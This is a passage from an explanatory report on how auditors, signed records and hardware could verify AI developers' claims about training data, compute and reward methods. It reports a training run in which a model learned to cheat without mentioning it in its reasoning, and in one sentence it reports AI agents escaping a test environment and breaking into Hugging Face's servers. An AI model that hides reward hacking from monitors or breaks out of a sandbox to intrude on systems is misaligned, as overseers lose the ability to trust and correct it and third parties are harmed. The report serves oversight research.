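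## Review by outside auditors with inside access

A developer can also let outsiders examine its confidential records without a lawsuit. In an audit, an independent party studies evidence that the public can't see and publishes a judgement based on it, such as whether a company's figure for training compute is right. Lawyers in a copyright case may have to keep what they learn secret, but an auditor's job is to report a conclusion. However, an auditor doesn't have the powers of a court or the EU's AI Office, so it normally sees only what the company has agreed to show.

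*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for such audits. It distinguishes verifying a specific claim from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or a company. Testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer network is an evaluation, and even a very good test may reveal nothing about whether the developer told the truth about training. The plan includes both verification and evaluation, but only for safety and security, and mainly for leading models whose weights are not public. An audit of this kind might cover a statement about what the reinforcement learning rewarded, but probably not a statement that publishers had licensed all the books used in training.

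### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Evidence about training | What could still get past the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | The company's written statements, plus use of several versions of the model | Any deliberate concealment |
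| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of how the company allocated its chips, parts of the training data, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All the training data, detailed logs, full access to the models, continuous accounting for compute | Collusion between several parties, compromised monitoring equipment or chips |
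| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly believes what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are typical and that the company isn't trying to deceive them. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch a company that is determined to lie, and AAL-4 should give enough confidence for an international treaty.

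Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. If a developer advertises an "independently audited" compute figure, readers therefore need to know the audit's level to tell whether anyone looked for a hidden training run. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was in use. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that the other two levels might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon.

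An auditor can also describe one model accurately and still mislead people about the company, because developers keep many checkpoints, customer versions and internal models, and the auditor may see only the best documented one. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the model they examined is the one customers use, since a developer could otherwise have one model's training history confirmed and sell a different model.

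### Confirming a token count and a data source

In the earlier invented example, a developer claims that it trained its model on 10 trillion tokens of licensed text. To confirm the number, an auditor would start with the training run's settings and logs. In each training step, the model reads a fixed number of passages of fixed length. If each step used 4,000 passages of 4,096 tokens and the log shows 610,000 steps, the model read about 10 trillion tokens. The auditor would also need the data files to recount the tokens in some of them, and the chips' scheduling records to check whether the steps took a plausible amount of time. If the developer rented the chips, the auditor should get the invoices directly from the cloud company.

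The auditor then has to connect the log to the released model by comparing the released weights with the last checkpoint. The auditor also has to check the first checkpoint, because the developer could have trained the model on another 4 trillion tokens before the log begins. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its loss should be close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 11.8 for 128,000 tokens. If the auditor measures a loss of 3 at the first checkpoint, the model had already been trained substantially before the log begins.

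To check a claim that the training text was licensed, the auditor has to match the publishers' contracts to the files that the training program read. A random sample is a good way to catch carelessness. If the auditor draws 300 passages, giving every token in the dataset an equal chance, and finds a valid licence for all of them, it can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the text is unlicensed. But 1% of 10 trillion tokens is 100 billion, enough for a million books of 100,000 tokens each. So the sample supports a claim that nearly all the text was licensed, but it is weak evidence about whether the developer also used a pirate library.

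An auditor looking for pirated books would do better to search the whole dataset for titles from known pirated collections and to read the download records of the people who gathered the data. An auditor at AAL-2 sees only parts of the training data, so it couldn't do the full search. Checking the claim "we trained only on licensed text" would therefore require an AAL-3 audit under the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, who did not consider that level feasible yet.

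### Why claims about methods need inside access

Statements about how a developer rewarded its model are even harder to check from outside, because the reward leaves little trace in the weights. Several developers have recently had to correct or qualify such statements, all of them about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text, or have other models read it, to detect cheating and other misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for admitting to misbehaviour in its reasoning, the model may learn to misbehave without admitting it. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning away from the grader, the program or model that scores each attempt during reinforcement learning.

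*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's longer report on the model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total amount of cheating also rose by 26%, silent cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

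Google says the run was small and not part of any production model, so the disclosure doesn't correct a claim about Gemini 4 Argon. But it does show how badly an outsider could misread a finished model. Someone who saw only the later reasoning would find fewer mentions of cheating and might conclude that the model had become more honest. An auditor who could read the grader's code and inputs would see the penalty directly.

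OpenAI made the same mistake in models that it released. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026), it reports that, against its own policy, graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, several "Instant" models and two "mini" models. OpenAI discovered the problem only when it built an automated system to look for it. It found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

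Anthropic had reported a similar fault for Claude Mythos Preview, which exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, citing how willingly OpenAI's models described their intention to misbehave. OpenAI then disclosed that some of its models had been trained in the same way. Redwood Research's staff know this subject well, but they could not tell from the models' behaviour that this had happened. Anthropic has since reported further training errors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists several from the company's August 2026 report, including a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

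These cases also reveal a weakness in audits that rely on written statements. An OpenAI manager who told an auditor in early 2026 that the company never graded its models' reasoning could have been perfectly sincere. To catch the error, the auditor would have needed to inspect what the graders received. Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random examples would probably have exposed Anthropic's larger fault, and simple probability supports this:

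| Share of training attempts affected | Chance that 100 random examples include one |
|---|---|
| 8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Over 99.9% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% |
| 0.01% (upper limit for an earlier fault in Opus 4.6) | 1% |

An auditor would need about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest fault at least once. Redwood Research proposes an automatic test that could handle that many. It changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checks whether the grader's score changes.

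### A review that changed a developer's answer

The best example of outsiders correcting a claim about training comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In August 2025 it began reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, including that the model had not been penalised for reasoning about deception and that no training had aimed to hide its abilities.

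Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody outside the company could have obtained this correction by testing the model, but METR apparently needed little more than a persistent follow-up question.

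METR had less success with compute. It could not directly verify the estimates Anthropic shared of how much more "effective compute" it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra computation. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR managed only one interview before it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, which is reassuring, but one person is a small sample.

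The review took about ten weeks and depended heavily on written answers, so it was closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. Its readers also have to trust METR, because Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain secret. METR had already used a similar checklist with OpenAI, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the answers made METR more confident in its test results for GPT-5. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for one of its later reports, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

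Outside reviewers can also say how far their agreement depends on trust. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI that the accidental grading had done little harm, and OpenAI added information to its post in response to the reviewers' questions. But OpenAI withheld the total amount of reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Without that figure, the reviewers could not calculate whether even a tiny share of faulty training might have been enough to change the model. They concluded that the analysis looked reasonable to a reader who trusted OpenAI but would not convince one who suspected the company of cherry-picking evidence.

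### Journal referees and data certificates

Scientific journal referees are also independent, but they normally work from a manuscript and the authors' replies rather than a company's records. Eight experts reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper for *Nature*. They asked for more detail about the training data and raised the accusation that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek replied that it had not trained R1 by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model, V3, was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text deliberately. The revised paper, which also contains the $294,000 cost figure, describes the questions used for reinforcement learning and how DeepSeek removed test questions from the pre-training data. DeepSeek conceded that its filter could have missed reworded test questions.

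DeepSeek also included an experiment that bears on the accusation. The company applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out. Qwen2-Math-7B learned to reason much better, and because it was released earlier, it can't have picked up the skill from the OpenAI model's answers. This shows that DeepSeek's method could work without distillation, but not that DeepSeek had avoided distillation when it made R1. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told *Nature*'s reporters that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had avoided it, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method was good enough by itself.

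Peer review turned a vague public denial into more specific statements that others could partly test. It did not confirm those statements against purchase records, account logs or the training data, as an audit would.

Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by Ed Newton-Rex in January 2024, offers something closer to an audit of a single claim. It certifies that a developer did not train a model on copyrighted work without a licence. All the training data must be supplied under a contract for training, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The developer must also investigate whether its suppliers hold the rights they are selling, and keep records of the data used for each model.

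Applicants describe their data and procedures in a written submission and pay a fee that depends on their revenue. The required records would make a later investigation much easier, and the duty to investigate suppliers addresses the problem Adobe had when contributors sold it images made with Midjourney. But the certificate depends mainly on the developer's own description, so a company that left out a pirated dataset might well receive one. It would then risk losing the certificate if an employee or a court case revealed the omission. The certificate is most informative about developers who are honest but might otherwise have been careless about licences.

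### Running an auditor's code on private data

An auditor may not need a copy of a training set to search all of it. With code-mediated access, the auditor writes a program and tests it on invented sample data. The owner checks that the program won't leak anything, runs it on the real data, and releases only the result. A publisher's expert could use this method to count how many of 10,000 book titles occur in a training set without reading any of its documents.

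The non-profit OpenMined makes software for this, called PySyft. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it on Nvidia H100 chips with secure enclaves, sealed areas that keep their contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The setup was meant to let the institute keep its test questions secret from the developer without the developer having to hand over its model. The partners have tried it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

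The demonstration concerned evaluation. If the same arrangement were used for training data, the developer would supply the files and could remove any pirated books before the auditor's program ran, so the program would find none. The auditor would also need proof that the files were the ones used in training, such as fingerprints that the developer had recorded before training began. Even so, code-mediated access could settle disputes in which the developer does not intend to cheat but is afraid to show its data to a competitor's expert.

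### Who pays and who approves the report

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to oblige. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard terms to stop companies shopping around, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. From AAL-3 upwards, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

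METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR still depends on the companies' cooperation, since a company that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next one.

The company may also have some control over the report's text. METR (2026) discloses at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Anthropic also reviewed METR's sabotage report before publication, and made no changes. METR described an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information but not approve or reject conclusions. A written rule limiting the company's review in this way would protect readers better than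 the absence of a fee, because it would still apply when an auditor had seriously damaging findings.

### Finding enough auditors

Few people understand large training runs well enough to spot a misleading log, and many of them work for the companies that auditors would examine. METR's single interview with an Anthropic employee suggests that such reviews can lack depth. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. This seems especially practical for training claims, since an accountant can check invoices for chips and a copyright lawyer can read licences. Machine learning specialists could then concentrate on the logs and reward code.

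The existing organisations can also cover more than one developer at a time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for a pilot exercise in early 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But that exercise was about the risks from AI agents inside the companies. Checking four companies' training data would be a much larger job.

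Cost is a bigger obstacle for small developers than for these four. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000–600,000 would cost 5–11% of the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training. A university or start-up with a much smaller model could easily pay more for the audit than for the training run. It therefore makes sense to reserve full audits for large developers and offer the rest cheaper checks of single claims.

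### Keeping secrets from leaking

Developers worry that auditors will pass their secrets to competitors, particularly if the auditors also work for other companies. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where buyers often appoint a "clean team" that can read the other firm's confidential files but takes no part in commercial decisions. Auditors could similarly work at the developer's offices and on its computers, and different auditors could see different parts of the evidence.

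An auditor that has agreed to keep a developer's information secret can also tell the public whether the secrecy is justified. METR read the full version of Anthropic's sabotage report and compared it with the public one. It said that Anthropic had marked all its redactions and that the reasons for them were justified on balance. It also asked Anthropic to summarise one important redacted passage, on how the company had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between models, and Anthropic added some information. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count that against the developer, as financial auditors do.

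### What employees may tell an auditor

Documents are rarely clear on their own, so auditors also need to talk to the people who ran the training. An engineer may know that a log is incomplete or that a grader was faulty. But employees have signed confidentiality agreements and depend on the company for their income, and they may keep quiet if they aren't sure what they are allowed to say.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 made this concern more pressing. The company had asked METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR published its findings in late August, and OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give very different reasons for the firings in the Associated Press story by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute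 over AI risks*.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. All three fear that how the company has talked about the dismissals will discourage other staff from disagreeing openly.

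Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because nobody has published the messages or the findings of the investigation. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, even when an auditor is present. But if a researcher whose job includes talking to an auditor can be dismissed for how he does it, his colleagues will probably tell the next auditor less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

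The best remedy is to settle the rules before the audit starts. The contract between company and auditor could list the subjects that staff may discuss and name someone outside management to decide doubtful cases. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting concealed information. Private interviews, such as those Anthropic allowed METR to arrange, also help, but they do little to protect an engineer if only two or three people could have known what the auditor learned.

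## Signed records and evidence from hardware

If employees are afraid to talk, an auditor relies more on documents, but a developer can edit a log or replace a dataset long after training has ended. Cryptography can easily expose such changes if the developer uses it during training. Showing that the records were accurate in the first place is much harder, and requires evidence from the chips or from someone else who could observe the training.

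### Committing to a dataset

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces digests of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, but even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a digest can be used to identify a file.

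A developer can therefore publish a digest of its dataset before training and keep the dataset secret. If a dispute arises, an auditor hashes the dataset and compares the result with the published digest, which cryptographers call a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) lists the two properties a commitment needs: it must reveal nothing about the data, and it must prevent anyone from passing off different data as the original. A plain digest has the second property but hides only what outsiders can't guess. If a developer publishes a digest of the name of its chip, a competitor can hash the names of likely chips and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the data before hashing and reveal that string only to the auditor.

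With a single digest for the whole dataset, the developer would have to hand over everything to prove that one file was in it. A Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs, avoids this. Suppose a dataset has four files: a news archive (A), court judgments (B), short stories (C) and forum posts (D). If H is the hash function and + means joining two strings, the developer calculates:

a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

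ab = H(a + b), cd = H(c + d)

root = H(ab + cd)

The developer publishes only the root. A year later, the publisher of the short stories asks whether they were in the dataset. The developer gives file C and the two digests d and ab to the publisher's expert. The expert hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get the root. If the result matches the published root, C was in the dataset, and the expert has not seen any other file. Doubling the number of files adds only one digest to the proof, so the proof for a dataset of a billion files needs just 30 digests, which take up less than a kilobyte.

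A Merkle tree can also show that a file is absent. The developer sorts the files by their digests and reveals the two adjacent digests that the missing one would fall between. An auditor has to confirm that the whole list is in order, but can do so without reading the files. The proof rules out only an exact copy. Adding one space to a novel changes its digest, and developers' cleaning software reformats nearly every document.

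A digital signature can show who made a commitment, which the commitment alone doesn't. The signer uses a secret private key to calculate a string from a document's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Forging a signature without the private key would take an impossible amount of computation, but someone who steals the key can sign anything.

### How a signed training record works

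A developer could commit to three datasets and later reveal whichever one suits it, so a useful commitment has to be tied to a particular model. Tan and colleagues propose a signed record with six kinds of entry:

| Entry | What it contains | How a checker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Names, versions or digests of the datasets, and how the developer sampled them | Hash the stored files and compare |
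| Code | Training scripts, configuration and exact code version | Read the code, including any grader |
| Software | Digest of the software environment, versions of important libraries | Rebuild the same environment |
| Settings | Digest of the learning rate schedule, batch size, random seeds and so on | Test settings that the developer discloses later |
| Hardware | Digest of the chip type and driver versions | Compare with purchase or rental records |
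| Run | Start and end times, digests of the logs and the finished weights | Hash the released model |

The last entry connects the record to the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can hash them and see whether the record describes that file. With signed records for both models, a reader of IBM's transparency report could have noticed immediately that its compute figure belonged to Granite 3.0, not 3.3, because the two files have different digests. Customers who use a model only through an online service have no file to hash, so the record is much less useful to them.

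Tan and colleagues also propose that companies check these records automatically before letting a model into their own systems. Software would accept the model, block it, or quarantine it if the evidence was insufficient. Their position paper contains a plan for measuring the delay this would cause, but no measurements.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, measured how long it takes to make a signed record. Their system produces an "AI bill of materials", a list of everything that went into a model, which is written by a platform instead of the developer. The developer uploads the data, a base model and the settings, and the platform runs the training, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the result. Making the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or 231. This added about 3% to the time of the shortest run and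 under 0.2% to the longest.

These tests used small models on one consumer-grade machine, and hashing takes longer with more data. Ten trillion tokens of English text take up roughly 40 terabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte a second would need about 11 hours, which is still negligible for a training run that lasts weeks, and a developer can divide the work among many cores.

The greater drawback is that developers can't run their own code on the platform, because they might use it to falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues allow only approved training programs, which currently handle simple classification and prediction tasks. No leading developer could train a language model with these programs. The team adds that popular commercial services, including Google Colab and Amazon SageMaker, have no built-in way to produce such evidence.

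An automatic record would help most with honest mistakes. If Pythia's training program had hashed its input file, the developers could have compared two hashes and discovered that they had named the wrong dataset for one of their models.

A record made at the end of training can also leave out something that happened in the middle. Liu and Sharma propose a chain of records that a developer can add to but can't remove anything from. Each record in such a chain usually contains a digest of the previous one, so a deletion breaks every later link. If the developer releases the weights and the training data, a verifier could confirm what data was used and that it didn't include test questions. If the developer releases the weights but not the training data, a verifier could confirm only that test questions weren't used. For a model available only as an online service, Liu and Sharma's system can't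 certify either.

### What a signature leaves unproved

A signature proves who made a statement, which bytes it describes, and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. Even if every digest matches and every signature is valid, a developer could have committed to a dataset of licensed text, trained on that text and a pirate library, and signed a record that lists only the licensed text.

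Photography has a similar problem. Some cameras now sign each picture along with the time and place, under an industry standard called C2PA. Balan and colleagues point out that cropping or resizing the picture breaks the link to the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then viewers have to trust the software. AI developers edit almost everything they collect. They extract text from web pages, remove duplicates and convert the rest to tokens. A publisher's signed article and the tokens used in training therefore have different digests, and only the developer's cleaning program connects them. Balan and colleagues say that current systems can't fully verify this processing stage.

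Still, signing a false record is riskier for a developer than publishing a false model card. The developer can't quietly revise the record once a dispute begins, and would find it hard to blame loose wording if an invoice or leaked file contradicted it.

### How a chip can vouch for a program

A trusted execution environment takes part of the record out of the developer's hands. It is a sealed part of a chip that runs code its owner can't alter unnoticed and signs a report of what ran. The signed report is called an attestation. A verifier who has never seen the machine can check it because of a chain of trust that starts with the chip maker:

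1. The chip maker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes the service through which Intel does this for its server processors.
2. When the program starts, the chip hashes the code and its configuration. This digest is called the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a new random number, which prevents the developer from reusing an old report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the chip binds this number and the measurement together in the report it signs.
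4. An Nvidia AI chip produces a report of its own. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), this lets a verifier confirm that the chip is genuine and running in its protected mode. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places Nvidia's report inside Intel's, so that one signature covers both.
5. The verifier checks the signatures back to Intel and Nvidia, then compares the measurement with the digest of a program that it has read and approved.

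To support a claim about training, the approved program also has to hash the data while reading it and the weights when it finishes, and the signed report has to include those digests. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system for large generative models that does this with an "incremental multiset hash". This kind of hash can be updated one document at a time and gives the same result however the data is shuffled. The result does change if documents are repeated, which could help a verifier distinguish ten trillion different tokens from two trillion used five times.

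This evidence prevents a developer from training with one program and reporting another. It could also support a claim that a model was trained from scratch, because the approved program can create the random starting weights inside the sealed environment. An auditor worried about a reward could confirm that the machine loaded the grader code they had read, but they would still have to find any fault in that code themselves. For example, OpenAI accidentally gave some graders access to its models' reasoning, and those graders would still have produced a valid attestation.

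### What the chip does not know about the data

A chip can record which bytes entered training, but not who or what wrote the text or how the developer got it. If someone puts pirated novels in a folder called "licensed" before training begins, the attestation will show that the program read that folder. A scanned copy and a pirated copy of the same novel can contain the same words, so even a complete record of the text might not show which one was used by a developer that acquired both kinds, as Anthropic did. Text written by a competitor's model would also be recorded as ordinary text. To check claims about licences, consent or distillation, a verifier still needs contracts, download records or the competitor's logs.

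The report also covers only the computation inside the sealed environment. A developer could run its experiments on other machines and present an attested final run as the whole effort. A standard attestation also identifies only the code that the machine loaded. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that this doesn't establish that a given operation ran or that the reported output came from it. It also warns that someone could replace a model's weights after the measurement.

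Speed is another difficulty, because most widely available trusted execution environments run on ordinary processors, which are far too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) suggests keeping only a small trusted program in the sealed environment while an unprotected AI chip does the heavy arithmetic. The trusted program would recalculate a random part of the results to catch errors or cheating. Newer AI chips can protect the training more directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up that encrypts data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chips, and from one AI chip to another. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that such protection can add substantial overhead, particularly when training involves large amounts of data. A leading developer would also have to collect and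 connect reports from thousands of chips.

### Trusting the chip and its maker

Researchers have broken the attestation or other protections of some current chips. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, cites several papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe such attacks. These weaknesses matter more for checking training claims than for the technology's usual purpose. A bank that rents a server wants protection from the cloud company, which has little to gain from attacking its own customer. A developer that wants to deceive a verifier may own the machine, have engineers who understand it and be able to work on it undisturbed for months. If it obtained a chip's secret key, it could sign a report about a training run that never happened. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that Nvidia did not design the protection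 on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

A verifier also has to trust the companies that made the chips. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, because it has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Even destroying a few samples to inspect them wouldn't prove that the other chips were identical.

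This matters more to some verifiers than to others. Rival governments checking a treaty may have good reason to suspect that a chip maker would help its own government. A novelist or a European regulator can probably accept Intel's and Nvidia's signatures, because neither company gains much by helping a developer lie about how it trained a model. For them, an attestation is useful evidence even though a determined and skilled developer might be able to forge one.

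### Witnesses outside the developer's control

The other approach is to get the evidence from someone, or something, that the developer doesn't control. The main options differ greatly in how soon anyone could use them:

| Witness | What it could confirm | Readiness | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's records | Type and number of chips, dates, GPU-hours | Billing records exist now, but outsiders rarely see them | The cloud company |
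| Network taps | Which data entered a cluster and which weights left it | Prototypes | Whoever guards the building and checks the taps |
| FlexHEG chips | Total compute, data used, some training methods | Proposal | The designers, factories and inspectors |

### Cloud companies' usage records

A cloud company has to measure how long customers use its chips in order to bill them, so its records could confirm a claim about GPU-hours without new technology. They could also show which of Writer's two conflicting descriptions of its chips was right. If Writer used only 512 H100s, the reported 340,000 GPU-hours would have taken about 28 days, and the bills should show whether it rented that many for that long. The cloud company could sign a short statement giving the chip type, hours and dates without revealing anything about the model's design.

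Such a statement would not show what the chips were doing. The developer may also have accounts with other cloud companies, and a verifier who doesn't know about those accounts can't ask for their records.

A register of everything the chips did could also support compute accounting, the method described earlier for ruling out a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could check the entries partly by re-running some of the work. A cluster of 2,048 chips has about 1.47 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 1.4 million of them, the remaining 75,000 or so would cover less than 3% of a run like DeepSeek-V3's. A developer could still spread a secret run over several years or many data centres.

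Usage records are only as independent as the company that keeps them. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so its usage records come from the developer itself. Amazon rents chips to Anthropic but is also one of its investors. A cloud company with no stake in the developer is a more independent source, though it will still want to keep a large customer happy.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic and send only the digests to an auditor, who could later demand the data behind any digest.

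*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how such a demand would work. The developer stores the original traffic and labels it, for example as a dataset or a saved model. The auditor chooses some digests at random, and the developer supplies the matching data to a sealed group of computers in its own building. The computers check that the data gives the right digests and fits the labels, then release only a short verdict. If the developer can't produce data with the right digest, it fails the check.

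The taps address the hardest part of a data claim better than a signed record does, because the developer doesn't choose what they record. If the developer brings a pirate library into the cluster along with the declared data, the taps record digests of both. Random checks can then put an upper limit on how much undeclared material there could be. If 0.1% of all pieces of traffic have a problem, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. As with an auditor's random sample of passages, though, even a share that small could contain a large collection of books. The auditor also has to recognise pirated books, since the taps don't show how the developer originally acquired the text.

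The method fails if data can get in another way, for example if someone carries in a disk or loads the files before the taps are in place. Cankaya's plan therefore depends on guards, cameras and inspections. He also suggests filling the machines' memory with random data to prove that nothing else is stored there. He estimates this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks.

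Monitoring training is harder than monitoring a service that answers questions. A few hundred chips can answer questions on their own, and the traffic in and out is mostly text. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of numerical data. The monitored area may have to include the whole cluster, or the taps may have to sample very fast internal connections, which Cankaya lists as an unsolved engineering problem.

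The individual parts are fairly ordinary technology. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic in Frankfurt. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, built prototype taps for AI verification in 2025 and 2026. Cankaya wants the complete system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet shown that the complete system would withstand a determined attempt to cheat.

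The design does not rely on any one chip. The developer recalculates the taps' digests to check that the taps aren't leaking secrets, and computers from at least three different suppliers must produce the same verdict each time. The parts that both sides must trust are simple, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. There would still be false alarms, because a mismatched digest could come from a faulty memory chip as well as from cheating. The two sides would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

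### Chips with built-in guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a proposed design, called FlexHEG, in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can observe everything going in and out. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret key that the device needs to sign its reports.

The second processor would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work, and other devices could add the receipts together. If three devices contributed 4 × 10²⁰, 5 × 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to an intermediate result, the combined receipt would record 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the end of training, the developer could give a regulator a receipt confirming that the total was below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. Receipts could also include digests of the training data, or show whether the developer used reinforcement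 learning.

Counting compute this way is difficult because some of the computation may have happened elsewhere. A teacher model can use a great deal of compute to generate answers, but they appear in the training data as ordinary text. The proposal treats this as an open problem that is probably solvable. This affects the EU's threshold because the AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation as part of training.

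In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. According to the FlexHEG proposal, published five months later, a very high standard of physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years. Anyone could inspect the design, but verifiers would also need confidence that the factories had followed it. Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same advanced chip, and recommends that researchers give such efforts much lower priority than systems in which each side checks the other's hardware.

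## Replaying samples of the training run

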